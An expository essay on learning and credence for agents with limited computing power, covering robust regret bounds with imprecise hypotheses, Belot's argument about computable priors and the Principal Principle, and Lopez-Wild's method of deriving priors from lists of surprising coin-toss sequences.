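An agent can use hypotheses that claim less, and are therefore more likely to be true, instead of changing how it updates. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (2025) develop this approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their hypotheses give a set of probability distributions over what follows each decision, rather than the exact probabilities used in the usual theory. The environment may pick a different member of the set every time, even in the way that is worst for the agent.

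Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays out with a probability that varies between 0.6 and 0.8 in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. The hypothesis that A pays out with probability 0.7 on every round is false, but the hypothesis that the probability is always at least 0.6 is true. Including the second hypothesis makes the problem realisable, even though the agent has no exact description of the machine. This matters for any agent that is smaller than its world and so cannot hold a complete model of it.

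The guarantees concern regret, which here is the difference between what the agent earns and the average earnings it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. If A is guaranteed to pay at least 60% of the time and B only 30%, an agent that knew this would always choose A and could expect at least 600 payouts in 1,000 rounds. An agent that had to learn this and expected only 550 would have a regret of 50. If regret grew with the square root of the number of rounds, the average regret per round would fall to a tenth with every hundredfold increase in rounds.

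Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with an average loss that falls as some power of the number of rounds. They hold for every hypothesis on the list, so there is no need to assume that the environment was drawn from a prior. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computing time the agent would need.

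The weakness of this approach is that a cautious hypothesis sets a low standard. The agent can have no regret while it earns 600 payouts, even if someone who understood machine A's pattern could earn much more. The hypothesis that anything might happen is certain to be true, but it guarantees nothing. A designer therefore still has to decide how specific the hypotheses should be, and requiring every distribution in each set to add up to one does not help with that.

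### Chances that no computer can match

Even if the chances in the world are normalised, an agent may be unable to match them. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent that knows the chances should adopt them as its credences. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) asks whether an agent can have a prior that satisfies a weak version of this principle whatever the chances turn out to be. He considers theories on which facts about chance are just facts about patterns in what happens. On one such theory, the chance of heads is the long-run proportion of heads. He models worlds as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

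In his simplest theory, the only chances are 0 and 1, so each sequence has a law that makes it certain. To follow the principle, the agent would need a positive credence in every sequence, since otherwise Bayes' rule gives no credences conditional on that sequence's law. Normalisation makes this impossible, because at most ten sequences can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The sequences with positive credence can therefore be listed 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such list can include every infinite sequence.

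If only the sequences that a computer can produce have laws, a list of those sequences exists, and weights that halve at each step give each one a positive credence. But by Putnam's argument, any prior that a computer can calculate gives some sequence on the list zero credence, so no person or machine could use a prior that gives them all positive credence.

Belot shows that all five of his example theories have this problem, including simple versions of the more popular ones. He thinks an account of rationality is unsatisfactory if it requires what no finite agent can do. Defenders of these theories would have to find one that a computable prior can satisfy, explain how rationality can demand the impossible, or weaken the principle. Belot shows that weakening the principle rescues some of the theories but not all.

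### Choosing a prior by listing surprises

An agent with limited powers still needs some prior, and it may not know which one expresses its opinions. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, imagines a student who tests oddly shaped coins made of an unfamiliar material. She does not trust the usual assumption that each coin has a fixed bias, and she has no exact credences about sequences of tosses. But she can name sequences that would surprise her, such as a long run of heads. Lopez-Wild turns this into a method with three steps:

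1. Write a procedure that produces smaller and smaller sets of increasingly surprising sequences.
2. Find the priors that agree, meaning those that give the first set a probability of at most 1/2, the second at most 1/4, the third at most 1/8 and so on.
3. Choose one of these priors, or a mixture of them.

Suppose the student's first set contains the sequences that start with three identical results, the second contains those that start with four, and so on. A fair coin is consistent with her list, because it gives these sets probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time fails on the first set, because it gives that set a probability of 0.73.

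Lopez-Wild proves that any such list agrees with at least one prior that a computer can calculate, provided the list does not treat every sequence as surprising. The proof gives the first set a probability of zero and divides the rest evenly wherever both results are still possible. In the example, the sequences starting 001 and 110 get 1/4 each, and those starting 010, 011, 100 and 101 get 1/8 each, for a total of one. This prior shows that a suitable one exists, but it would be a bad one to use, because the student would have to divide by zero if the first three tosses all landed heads.

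The list can also contain more information than the student intended. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time passes her first five tests but fails the sixth, because it gives eight identical results a probability of about 1/57, and the limit is 1/64. If her sets had required three identical results, then six, then nine, the same coin would have passed every test. Both lists eventually single out the same two sequences, all heads and all tails, so how fast a list shrinks can decide which priors are acceptable. Someone with only a vague sense of what is surprising may have no opinion about that speed.

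Many priors will usually agree with a list, and Lopez-Wild suggests mixing them with positive weights that add up to one. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that each prior in the mixture assigns probability one to the mixture's credences converging to its own. Under each of these priors, the exact weights therefore matter less as data accumulates. The theorem does not guarantee that any of the priors describes the coins. If the tosses follow a pattern that all the priors exclude, the student can reach the same confident prediction from any of them and still be wrong.
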